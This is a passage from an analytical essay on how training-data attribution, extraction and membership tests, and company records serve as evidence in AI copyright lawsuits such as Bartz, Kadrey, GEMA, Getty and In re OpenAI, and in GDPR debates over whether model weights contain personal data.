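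The rankings also depended on the training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or training algorithm and rescored the same blocks of text, the correlation between the old and new rankings was at most 0.09. This is not necessarily a flaw when the claim is about one specific model, since that model came from a single run. But it means an expert cannot train a similar model and substitute its rankings for the original's.

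### What the highest-ranked documents contain

A litigant may care less about how well a method predicts losses than about whether it ranks the right document first. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented facts, such as made-up functions that always return the same value. They trained Qwen3.5-4B further on documents stating these facts, so the model could only have learned them from those documents. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10%, and the figure for EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. A news story that dozens of outlets have rewritten would present the same difficulty. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the form of the question reduced TRAK's figure to almost zero.

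BM25, an ordinary search formula that ranks documents by the rare words they share with a query, did well throughout, but the test favored it because each made-up function had a unique name. Other comparisons give conflicting results on whether word search or attribution works better. In *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers planted false facts, for example by changing Italy to Canada, and retrained the model without the ten documents ranked highest for each. Removing the documents picked by attribution reduced false answers more than removing those picked by simpler methods.

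Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the standard loss. If the model gives a token the probability *p*, the gradient of that loss contains the factor (1 − p), so tokens the model predicts confidently contribute little to it. They switched to a loss without this factor and scored each document only by its ten most influential tokens. These changes raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. In a separate retraining test, removing the documents EK-FAC ranked highest lowered the model's factual accuracy by 46% with both changes and by 30% without them.

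Attribution with the usual loss may underrate the texts that a model has memorized best. The gradient of that loss includes a factor of one minus the token's probability. If a model gives each token of a passage a probability of 0.98, the gradient is only a fiftieth of the size it would be without this factor. Yu and colleagues advise caution in using existing methods for copyright questions.

Sindlinger and colleagues studied facts learned in ordinary training by training one model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. For facts that only the first model got right, at most 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts. With K-FAC, 66% mentioned only one part. Some of those sentences may have helped, since a model trained on many sentences about France is more likely to give it as an answer.

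Their experiment also shows that a single source may matter little. The full model got roughly 660 of the tested facts right, and the model trained without the key sentences still got about 400 of those right. Someone who has a court report removed from the training data cannot assume that the next model will be unable to produce the information about them in the report.

### Why attribution seldom proves use

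An outsider with the weights of an open model can compute an influence score for any text, including a novel published after the model was trained, because the formula requires only the text's gradient. The score estimates what the novel would have contributed if the developer had trained on it, so a high score is not evidence that the developer did. To find the most influential training items, an outsider needs a list of what was in the training data.

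Using attribution to prove that a developer trained on a work is circular, because attribution requires access to the training data. OLMoTrace searches the full corpus, and MAGIC needs the corpus, its order and the details of every training step. Someone with that material can search for the disputed work directly, with a tiny fraction of the computation. A possible exception is a developer who trained on a thorough paraphrase, which a word search would miss. Attribution would then identify the paraphrase, but someone would still have to connect it to the original.

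Research on what models know follows the same order. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared OLMo 2's answers on material it was trained on with its answers on material it was not. They separated the two by searching the public training data for exact mentions of each topic, rather than by examining the model, and treated questions about later events as unseen. The largest model answered 80–83% of the questions on trained material correctly and about 44% of those on later events. This gap overstates the effect of training, because the researchers had dropped later questions that any of the models answered correctly in preliminary tests. A correct answer to a multiple-choice question is also weak evidence that a text was in the training data.

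### Working back from released weights

One line of research does try to recover training data without having the corpus. Developers often release a base model together with a version that they trained further on undisclosed data. The difference between the two sets of weights is the combined effect of that further training. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, searched a large collection of public text for a set S that would produce a similar difference. Their method looks for the set with the highest value of

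Σ u(x) · (θ_final − θ_base), summed over the texts x in S,

where u(x) is the change that one training step on x would make to the weights, θ_base is the list of weights before the further training and θ_final the list after it. Choosing the texts with the highest individual values gives many near-duplicates, so the method adds texts one at a time and takes account of those already chosen. To save computation, it uses only the model's last layer. It also repeats the comparison at points between the two sets of weights, since the direction of training changes along the way.

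In one experiment, the hidden data was 10,000 news items labeled by topic. The researchers selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, labeled them with the final model, and trained a new model on them. The new model classified 80% of news items correctly, compared with 66% after training on randomly chosen passages and 88% after training on the real data. For a Llama model with 3 billion weights that had been further trained on web documents, the selected texts reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the real data.

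These texts are good substitutes for the hidden data, not the data itself. The Wikipedia passages could not have been the news items, and they were hardly closer to them in meaning than random passages were. Their distance from the news items was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages, while the real items would have scored about 0.69. The method always returns the requested number of texts, even if none of them came from the hidden data.

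Morris and colleagues also mixed the real data into the collection. As its share rose from about 10% to 90%, the selected set came closer to the original, and they conclude that someone might be able to use the method to locate leaked training data. However, a random selection would also contain more real items as their share rose. Proving that a particular text was used in training would require the false positive rate for individual texts, which the study does not give. The method also requires the model's weights from before the training in question. It could give a lead to someone who suspects that a company fine-tuned Llama on her articles, but it offers little to a novelist whose book was in Llama's original training data.

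### Dividing the money

Even when a developer admits using a work, or the training corpus proves that it did, the parties may still disagree about how much value the work added to the model. Attribution methods address this question directly by estimating each work's influence. In theory, a court could apportion damages, or a collecting society could distribute license payments, in proportion to that influence.

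Leaving out one work at a time is a poor way to divide credit among contributors. Suppose two news agencies supplied the same report, and a model's answer is worth $10 if the training data included at least one copy and nothing otherwise. Removing one copy changes nothing, so each agency's measured contribution is zero, although together they account for the whole $10. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, instead averages each contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Each agency adds $10 in the order where it comes first and nothing in the other, so each receives $5. The result is fairer but much harder to compute. For 20 publishers there are about a million combinations, and an exact calculation would need a model trained on each.

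Adding up individual influence scores can fail just as badly. In the arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues, worked examples were heavily over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks of text, and their average score was close to zero. A payment based on the sum would have been negligible. Yet when the researchers removed all the worked examples from a later stage of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of text at random. (The test problems had the same format as the worked examples, which probably increased the difference.)

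Retraining a model without a publisher's whole archive is a sounder basis for payment than influence scores for single articles. Lee and colleagues' results for whole families of data were consistent across training runs, but their rankings of individual blocks were not. The developer would probably have to run such experiments on smaller models, and the parties could then dispute whether the results apply to the commercial one. They would also have to agree on what to measure, since an archive may improve a model's answers about local politics but not its computer code. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in influence estimates could lead to unfair compensation and unwarranted blame.

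A work's influence on a model can also come from material that copyright does not protect. A history book, for example, may improve a model mainly through its facts, which nobody owns. A license fee can cover that contribution, but including it in damages for copying the author's wording is harder to justify.

### Judging the developer's choices

Attribution can also show whether a developer's decisions made memorization worse. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines two decisions behind Pythia. The creators of its training data, the Pile, combined 22 datasets and repeated those they considered best, so Pythia was trained on Wikipedia, for example, up to three times.

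To study the repetition, Wei and colleagues relied on the Pile's random division into training and test documents. They fitted the equation

Y = α + βD + ε,

where Y is a measure of how well the model has memorized a document, D is 1 for training documents and 0 for test documents, α is the average for test documents and ε is the remaining variation. Because the division was random, β estimates the causal effect of including and repeating a document. They used up to 1,000 documents per dataset and four measures, including the loss, the Min-K% score and the model's ability to continue a text exactly for ten tokens. In the version of Pythia with 6.9 billion weights, β was small on all four compared with the differences between datasets. They conclude that repeating a document a few times did not substantially increase its memorization.

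The design is strong, but an average can hide a few heavily memorized works, as it did in the tests on Books3. It also compares documents that the model was trained on up to three times with documents it was never trained on, so it does not isolate the effect of training on a document more than once.

No such random division exists for the decision to include a whole dataset, so Wei and colleagues turned to correlation. For typical snippets from each dataset, they counted similar snippets elsewhere in the Pile and found that datasets with more of these neighbors had a lower loss. They then predicted how the loss would rise if the developer had left a dataset out:

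predicted rise in loss = k × log(N / N′),

where N is the number of neighbors, N′ is the number that would remain and k is the strength of the relationship across the 22 datasets. If a snippet has 200 neighbors and 50 come from its own dataset, log(N / N′) is 0.29. If 180 do, it is 2.3, and the predicted rise is eight times as large. For most datasets the predicted change was small, because similar text was plentiful elsewhere. The main exceptions were court opinions and biomedical papers.

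This evidence is much weaker because it rests on 22 data points, and datasets differ in many ways besides their number of neighbors. The number of neighbors also correlated poorly with exact continuation, the measure closest to copying. Wei and colleagues present the method as a way to decide which retraining experiments are worth running.

They connect both analyses to a proposed legal standard of "fair learning", which they define as "a training regime that does not substantially increase the memorization of copyrighted data". Under the proposal, a plaintiff would first show unauthorized copying during training. Because the developer has the data and the expertise, it would then have to show that its training decisions did not contribute substantially to memorization. The plaintiff could respond by pointing to particular decisions or gaps in the analysis. Judges would decide how much memorization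 is too much.

Wei and colleagues also recommend that developers hold out a random part of any data they plan to emphasize. The *New York Times* alleges that its articles received extra weight in training. If the developer had given that weight to a random half of the articles and normal weight to the rest, it could now measure how much memorization the extra weight caused.

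## How copyright courts have treated technical evidence

Courts have decided the main copyright cases on AI training largely on company records and admissions, with little analysis of the models. An American claimant must prove that she owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected expression. She can prove copying directly, for example with a download log, or indirectly, by showing that the defendant had access to the work and produced something too similar to be a coincidence. Evidence from a model is indirect. Claimants have seldom needed it because, as Lemley and Cooper note, developers concede that their training data contained the works and argue that the copying was fair use. Fair use is an American defense that permits some unlicensed copying, depending on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work.

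### Records and admissions

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training the Claude models on books was fair use. He did not extend that ruling to the pirated books Anthropic kept as a permanent library. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, he sent that claim to trial and certified a class of authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded from certain pirate datasets. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books.

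Class membership in Bartz v. Anthropic depended on whether an author's book was among the downloaded files, not on whether Claude had memorized it or Anthropic had trained on it. Judge Alsup assumed, as the authors contended, that the trained models retained compressed copies of their works, and he still found the training to be fair use. The authors did not allege that Claude had given infringing text to its users. Better evidence about the weights would probably not have helped them in his court.

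Comparing texts proved copying in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, but the texts were training data, not a model's outputs. Ross had trained a legal search tool on questions written with the help of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* says the court relied partly on a concession by Ross's expert and partly on its own reading. The court compared 2,830 questions with the matching headnotes and court opinions, and found that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes. For these headnotes, the wording of the question closely followed the headnote but not the opinion. The opinion served as a kind of control, because a question and a headnote might resemble each other only because both borrowed from it. An appeals court ruled on the case in September 2026, and OpenAI argues that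 its training is different from Ross's.

Company records can also show why a developer trained on a work, which no test of the model can. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), music publishers rely on Anthropic's admission that it trained Claude on their lyrics. They also argue that company records show Anthropic wanted Claude to answer requests for lyrics. Anthropic maintains that it only wanted to teach the model language patterns. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that the judge complained at the fair use hearing on October 30, 2026, that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute.

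### Fifty words in *Kadrey v. Meta*

The authors suing Meta presented expert evidence on how much of their books Llama could reproduce, but it did not help their case. Judge Vince Chhabria found that Llama would produce no more than about 50 words from any of their books, even with prompts designed to make it recite its training data. He ruled for Meta in June 2025, mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. According to Contreras (2026), neither side had made an early appeal of the fair use ruling by July 2026, and the court had scheduled a trial on other issues.

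The 50-word finding does not necessarily conflict with the extraction study of 200 books, in which Llama 3.1 70B had memorized much of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs. The judge's figure is the length of the longest run of words the model reproduced, while the study measured what share of a book lies in separate runs of about 37 words. A model could reproduce hundreds of such runs without exceeding 50 words at a time. The experts may also have tested different versions of Llama.

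A coverage figure would have given Judge Chhabria more complete information about what Llama stores, at least for Coates's book, but it might not have changed the result. His ruling depended on the effect on the market, and readers who must type in half of each passage to get the other half are unlikely to use Llama as a substitute for buying the book.

### Lyrics in Munich and photographs in London

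In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart on whether a model was a copy of works in its training data, and they reached opposite conclusions. Lemley and Cooper point out that the courts were looking at different kinds of model and had different evidence.

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on them. ChatGPT returned much of the text in response to simple requests, and the Munich Regional Court ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) observe in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* that the court also relied heavily on computer science research about memorization. The court concluded that the model itself contained copies of the lyrics and that the outputs were further copies.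 The decision is under appeal.

Like extraction researchers, the Munich court took a long output from a short prompt as evidence that the model had stored the lyrics. It did not need to know which weights held them. Lyrics appear on many websites, so the outputs alone could not have shown where OpenAI got them, but OpenAI's position on training made their source unimportant.

In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion. Getty could not show that training had taken place in the United Kingdom, and it dropped its claims about training along with its copyright claims about the model's outputs. Its remaining copyright argument was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy", the model itself, into the country. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it would have infringed copyright if Stability had done so in the United Kingdom.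 It did not contend that the weights contained its photographs.

Judge Joanna Smith heard technical experts from both sides. In a passage that Lemley and Cooper quote, she found that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images, and that a single image has only a limited effect on them. She held that a model that has never stored or reproduced a work is not an infringing copy of it. In December 2025, she gave Getty permission to appeal on that point. Haviv and colleagues add that Getty could make the model produce its trademark only with prompts that imitated the exact structure of real Getty captions.

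The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Smith's description is accurate for most training images, but researchers have made Stable Diffusion generate near-exact copies of a few, such as the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz. If Getty had proved that the model could generate such a copy of one of its own photographs, the English court would have had to answer the same question as the Munich court.

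### Three views on whether weights are a copy

Lemley and Cooper report that American courts have not decided whether a model's weights can be a copy of a memorized work. Several have rejected a broader theory, that a model is an infringing adaptation of every work its developer trained it on. The narrower question matters most for open-weight models. If Llama contains a copy of a novel, every company that downloads the weights makes another copy, even if nobody ever prompts the model for the novel. Fair use might still excuse that copying.

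The U.S. copyright statute requires a work to be "fixed" in a material object from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with or without a machine. A compressed file on a disk qualifies. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that, by this definition, a model's weights are a copy of whatever the model has memorized. The Copyright Office took a similar view in 2025, though Lemley and Cooper object that it cited no cases in support.

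Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only where the work is easy to extract. (Lemley has represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in such cases.) On their account, a court would probably find a copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* in Llama 3.1 70B, because a simple procedure reliably produces the book. It would not find one of *Sandman Slim*, which the researchers could not extract after thousands of attempts. The hard cases are works that appear only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. If one answer in 1,000 matches the book, it is odd to say that the model already stored that answer without saying the same of the other 999.

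They compare this with a word processor, which can produce any novel but contains none, because the user has to supply all the words. The comparison becomes more exact if one counts the information that a user must add to select a passage from everything the model might write:

information needed = −log₂ P(passage | prompt), in bits.

One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A 50-token passage takes one bit to specify if the model gives it a probability of 50%, and about 10 bits if the probability is 0.1%. A program that treated all 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary as equally likely would need about 17 bits per token, or 850 for the passage. The threshold that Cooper and colleagues used for *The Da Vinci Code*, a probability of 10⁻²¹, corresponds to about 70 bits, which is much closer to what a stored file would need than to what a word processor would. A saving in bits is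 a sign of copying only if it exceeds what ordinary prediction achieves, and the most predictable passage in Dan Brown's newer novel, which was not in the model's training data, also needed about 70 bits.

Haviv and colleagues argue that memorizing a work does not in itself amount to copying it. They accept that a model encodes information about its training data, but argue that courts have traditionally asked whether people can retrieve a work, not just whether the information is present. They write that an encrypted file is arguably not a copy if nobody has the key, although it holds as much information as the readable version. They also stress the user's role in choosing a prompt and supplying text from the work. Proofs that a model must retain some information about its data do not help a claimant much, since they do not distinguish protected wording from facts and ideas. Haviv and colleagues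 want courts and auditors to concentrate on outputs.

### A passage that only an expert can recover

Interpretability could create cases in which no prompt makes a model recite a certain page of a novel, but an expert with the weights can recover the page by training a separate decoder on the model's activations.

Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition covers the page because it includes reconstruction "through any means", but the page must come from the model. A decoder that has learned the novel could supply the missing words, as a detailed prompt can. To check for this, the expert would need to run the same decoder on a similar model that never trained on the novel, and if the page still appeared, the decoder would be the source.

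Under the test that Lemley and Cooper predict, the page would probably not be a copy, because recovering it is far from straightforward. The answer therefore depends on the available tools. If someone released the decoder as a free program, recovery would become easy and the same weights might count as a copy. Lemley and Cooper call the likely legal result unsatisfying as policy. They expect better extraction methods to reveal more memorized text, so courts may well face this problem.

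The encryption analogy also becomes less favorable to the developer once the expert has a working decoder, because the decoder serves as a key. Haviv and colleagues offer a closer comparison. They argue that attacking a model is less like opening a PDF than like reconstructing a deleted file from a disk, which a specialist can do with prior knowledge and invasive techniques. A control model would address their concern about prior knowledge, but not their view that the law should look at what users receive.

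A claimant with such a page would therefore have to rely on Cooper and Grimmelmann's reading, which no American court has adopted. Even if a judge accepted that reading, a copy that only a specialist can read is weak evidence of lost sales, and the developer could still argue fair use.

### Twenty-four outputs in 20 million conversations

The largest test of these arguments is *In re OpenAI*, which combines about a dozen lawsuits by authors and news publishers before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. In September 2026, both sides asked him to decide the main issues without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein approved 56 briefs from outsiders on November 6. He had not ruled by mid-November.

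The authors suing OpenAI do not use model analysis to prove training. *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026) states that the defendants do not dispute copying the authors' works. It describes downloads from the pirate library LibGen in 2018 and later, and cites employees' statements about where the books came from. It also alleges that OpenAI hid the source in its GPT-3 paper by renaming the datasets known internally as "Libgen1" and "Libgen2" to "Books1" and "Books2".

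The technical dispute is about how often the models reproduce text, which bears on fair use. In its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), which answers the news publishers, OpenAI reports that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 (0.00012%) that reproduced the publishers' articles word for word. The publishers' experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. (The lowest rate would be less than half a conversation in 20 million, so the experts cannot all have used the same denominator.) The longest runs were 29 and 43 words, one below and one above the 37 or so that researchers usually require. In the cases brought by authors, OpenAI puts the rate at no more than 0.00007%, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026).

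OpenAI's brief also describes tests in which experts chose the prompts.

| Who ran the test | Material | Result, as OpenAI reports it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 20 million user conversations | 24 word-for-word reproductions |
| OpenAI's expert | Prompts about 710 random articles, over 68,000 outputs | None |
| OpenAI's expert | Over 9,400 adversarial prompts for 19 random articles | 2.3% of the text on average |
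| Experts for the *Times*, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis | Over 250 million prompts, including to non-public models | Some text from under 2.6% of the articles, and under 4.4% of each of those on average |

The test on 19 articles is weak evidence about the rest, because memorization is concentrated in a few works. If 2.6% of articles were extractable, a random sample of 19 would contain none of them about 61% of the time. A random sample of 710 would contain about 18, so the lack of any reproduction in the test of that size is probably due more to its ordinary prompts than to the choice of articles. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the *Times* alone is suing over 6,030,928 articles. If 2.6% of those were extractable, the total would be more than 150,000.

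Reproductions are rare in user conversations, but at a rate of 24 in 20 million, every billion conversations would contain about 1,200 of them. OpenAI's central point, that people rarely use ChatGPT to read old news articles, is still fair. However, the rate depends on what users ask for and what the filters let through, so it cannot show how much text is in the weights.

### The publishers' answer

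The publishers had challenged the sample two months earlier in their *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (2026). They alleged that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, and that some deletions continued after the court ordered it to preserve the data. They also alleged that OpenAI replaced millions of the conversations they had requested with others, and redacted so much of the rest that the logs became unusable. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample for any purpose and to find that the full logs contained substantial reproduction of their articles.

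If the sample were random, it would be large enough. Its 24 cases would imply a true figure between about 15 and 36 per 20 million. The publishers object that the missing conversations may differ from the surviving ones, which a larger sample would not correct. Their allegations alone do not show whether any bias raises or lowers the figure. Determining that would require comparing the deleted or replaced conversations with the others, using whatever records of them survive.

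The number also depends on what counts as a relevant conversation. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the publishers' expert had expected between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations to contain relevant information. That would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in the sample, or 8 to 50 times the number of word-for-word cases. A close paraphrase of an article might also be relevant to the publishers' claims, although copyright doesn't protect the facts in the article.

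The figures may matter less to the publishers' own request for summary judgment, which covers only training, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). But outputs are still relevant to whether training was fair. Matthew Sag, a law professor who supports neither side, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that courts should judge fairness by what a model produces under realistic conditions. If Judge Stein agrees, 250 million prompts from experts will count for less than 20 million conversations with users, and text recoverable only from the weights will count for even less.

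### From the complaint to the training data

Model evidence is more useful at the start of a lawsuit, when the claimant has no access to company records. An American complaint must allege enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the judge assumes at this stage that those facts are true. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), the authors suing OpenAI met this requirement for copying by alleging that the company had access to their books and that ChatGPT's outputs were based on them. The judge also considered sample outputs they had submitted.

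A membership test could serve the same purpose for a work that the model does not reproduce. The claimant would not need to prove the test's exact false positive rate, because the judge does not weigh competing evidence at this stage. A score on one book would still be a weak basis for a complaint, so a sensible lawyer would add evidence that the developer used a collection containing the book.

A lawsuit against Databricks shows how disclosure can strengthen a claim. Judge Charles Breyer first dismissed the authors' claim about its DBRX models, but allowed them to try again if disclosure produced supporting facts. The new version tied the books directly to DBRX and cited statements by employees. Breyer let it proceed in April 2026 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss and Strike*, 2026).

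The authors did not allege that the books were in the final training data of DBRX, only that Databricks had copied them while developing it. Databricks argued that such copying was too remote from the finished product, and Breyer replied that he could not settle a factual dispute at that stage. If the authors are right about the facts, a perfect membership test on the released model would correctly show that Databricks had not trained it on their books, but would miss the copying that the lawsuit is about.

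Once a claim survives, the parties negotiate over how experts may examine the data. In 2024, OpenAI told the New York court that it had no efficient tools for searching its training datasets. The court approved a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs' experts could search the data on laptops that OpenAI provided. The publishers allege that OpenAI could in fact search the data, and that this emerged only when its witness testified a second time, in April 2026. If so, a text search could have answered a question on which the parties spent two years and many cross-country trips.

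The publishers' experts could send hundreds of millions of prompts, some to models that OpenAI has never released. Those prompts are enough for extraction, but probes and feature analysis require the models' activations. A court could compel access to these under a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and how they may use it. American courts already let the other side's experts read secret source code on a secured computer under such orders. An expert who wants to fit a probe to a large model would also need powerful hardware in the secured room and permission to take the results out. A judge would ask whether the likely benefit justified the burden, and a plaintiff who can already search the corpus would have difficulty showing that it did.

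### Whether a judge would admit the method

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows an expert to testify at an American federal trial only if the judge finds it more likely than not that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and on a reliable method, reliably applied. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judges to consider, including whether the method can be tested, its known or potential error rate, the standards that govern its use, peer review, and acceptance in the field. A method does not have to satisfy every factor, and the other side can still challenge admitted evidence before the jury.

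Text extracted from an open-weight model should do well as evidence, because any expert can download the same weights, repeat the test and run it on books the model has never seen. With a commercial chatbot, the other side may question how the expert got the result. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI asked the court for the prompts behind the exhibit of copied articles in the *Times*'s complaint, and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it. A claimant should therefore keep every prompt, including the ones that failed, because without them nobody can calculate how many attempts a match took.

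The main difficulty with membership inference is that nobody can measure its error rate for the disputed book itself. A judge might admit the evidence and leave this weakness to cross-examination, or exclude it for that reason. The ranking test for a planted canary avoids this objection.

Probes have the same problem. Sparse autoencoder features are weakest on repeatability. The findings depend on the random seed, and a judge could reasonably conclude that such a method lacks adequate standards. A judge might also find a feature for a novel's hero irrelevant if the dispute is over whether the developer trained on the novel itself.

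These are predictions, because a search for filings and rulings that rely on probes, features or training data attribution found none. Experts may still have used them, since parties file many expert reports under seal and the public briefs in *In re OpenAI* have whole paragraphs blacked out. Sag's brief comes closest to an exception. It cites a 2026 study by Zheng Dai and David Gifford, *Outputs of Generative Diffusion Models Are Often Unattributable*. As its title suggests, the study is more useful to someone who doubts that an output can be traced to one owner's work.

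Parties already fight over research in court. OpenAI has asked Judge Stein to exclude an academic paper and an expert report based on it, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*. That paper is about AI-written books diluting the market for human ones, so the outcome will be of little help in predicting how courts will treat evidence from inside a model.

### Missing records and presumptions of use

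Even with disclosure, records may not cover every work. The news publishers are suing over about 10.8 million articles. According to PPC Land, OpenAI says that the publishers' experts tie only 6.3 million of these to training and that there is no evidence it copied the other 4.5 million.

A membership test might fill a small part of such a gap. Suppose OpenAI trained on half of the 4.5 million articles, and the test performed as well as the best one in Banaei and colleagues' experiment, which caught 3.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. The test would correctly flag 85,500 articles, wrongly flag 22,500, and miss more than two million that were used. A flagged article would have a 79% probability of having been in the training data, which is enough for a civil case. If OpenAI had trained on only a tenth of the 4.5 million, that probability would fall to 30%. These figures also assume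 a nearly perfect reference model, which the publishers lack. Pooling the articles would not be enough, because each publisher has to prove infringement of particular works.

Sometimes a developer has deleted the training data. In November 2025, Law360 reported that a judge had ordered OpenAI's in-house lawyers to hand over their messages about deleted training datasets. Under American law, if a party destroyed electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavorable to that party. To get this instruction, the claimant has to prove the intent behind the deletion, and internal messages are better evidence of intent than anything in the model's weights.

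Some European lawmakers want to shift the burden of proof to developers without requiring bad intent. Members of the European Parliament have called for a presumption that a developer used a work if the developer has not met its duty to disclose its training data. A bill that French senators introduced in December 2025 would presume use when any indication from a system's development, deployment or output makes the use plausible. The developer could then prove otherwise.

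Under a rule like the French one, a technical test would only have to make training plausible, not prove it by itself, so a membership score too weak for an American trial might be enough. Such a rule would also lead to more false accusations. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidate books, a test with a 5% false positive rate would leave the developer with 65 claims to answer, 45 of them unfounded.

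A developer with a searchable corpus could respond to the presumption with little effort, at least where the claim concerns an exact copy. Excerpts, translations and paraphrases would be harder to rule out. A developer that had deleted its corpus might be unable to rebut the presumption even if it had never used the book, which gives developers a strong reason to keep their records.

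## Personal data in models and privacy law

Someone who complains about a model under privacy law does not have to show that it holds anyone's exact words. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". If a model reveals that a man has diabetes, that is personal data whether the model quotes his medical file or paraphrases it. False statements about a person can also be personal data, and a company that holds inaccurate personal data must take reasonable steps to correct or erase it.

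Under the GDPR, a person is identifiable if someone could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", considering the cost, the time and the available technology. A better extraction tool can therefore make the GDPR apply to a model whose weights have not changed. The GDPR also requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it complies, whereas in a copyright dispute the claimant has the burden of proof.

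### Whether fragments of a name relate to anyone

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, published in July 2024 by the data protection authority of the German city-state of Hamburg, argues that language models store no personal data. A model splits the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights record how such tokens tend to follow one another. The tendency of "ller" to follow "Mü" is a fact about German rather than about any particular Mia Müller. The EU's Court of Justice has treated coded strings such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but each of those, unlike the tokens, refers to one person or one person's property.

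The Hamburg authority does not think extraction changes this. It argues that a model's output may match its training data by coincidence, and that a deliberate attack takes expertise and access to the training data for comparison. Such an attack may also be illegal in Germany, and illegal or disproportionate means of identification do not count in deciding whether data is personal. One research team estimated the cost of extracting personal data from ChatGPT at about $200. The authority replies that this covered only the queries, not the experts or the work of checking the results against nine terabytes of text.

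Under the Hamburg view, people can demand access, correction or erasure only for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, not for the model itself. A company may also, on this view, use a model that someone else trained unlawfully. The Danish authority had earlier compared a model to a statistical report, which is not personal data even if the underlying survey data was.

The argument about fragments would also imply that a letter stored on a disk contains no personal data, since its individual characters reveal nothing. The relevant question is whether the weights make one person's details much more probable after her name than they would otherwise be. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce almost an entire novel, so weights can record long, specific sequences as well as general language patterns. The objection about cost is also weaker for an individual, who doesn't need the training corpus to recognize her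 own phone number.

The Hamburg authority's paper also cites interpretability research in which Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it, which made a chatbot talk about the bridge constantly. The authority takes this as a sign that nobody can adjust a model's weights selectively without risking its overall function. But the experiment also shows that a model can represent one particular thing in a form researchers can find, which fits poorly with the claim that training strips out references to specific individuals.

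### Anonymous only after a thorough check

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a different position five months later. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights. Authorities should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. For each person whose data the developer used in training, two likelihoods must be insignificant:

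- that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain it through queries, whether or not they meant to.

The opinion is relevant to interpretability because it defines extraction to include deducing personal data from the model itself, with little or no prompting. If an expert could read a phone number out of a model's activations with reasonable effort, the developer could not defend itself by saying that the chatbot never reveals it. Authorities may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can use. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice.

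The board also lists membership inference among the attacks that a model should resist. The Hamburg authority disregards these tests because they concern what a developer used in training, not what the model stores. The authority is right that membership does not prove storage, but a person's presence in a dataset can itself be personal information. The board's footnote on inference attacks cites the paper in which Zhang and colleagues argue that such tests cannot prove that a model was trained on particular data.

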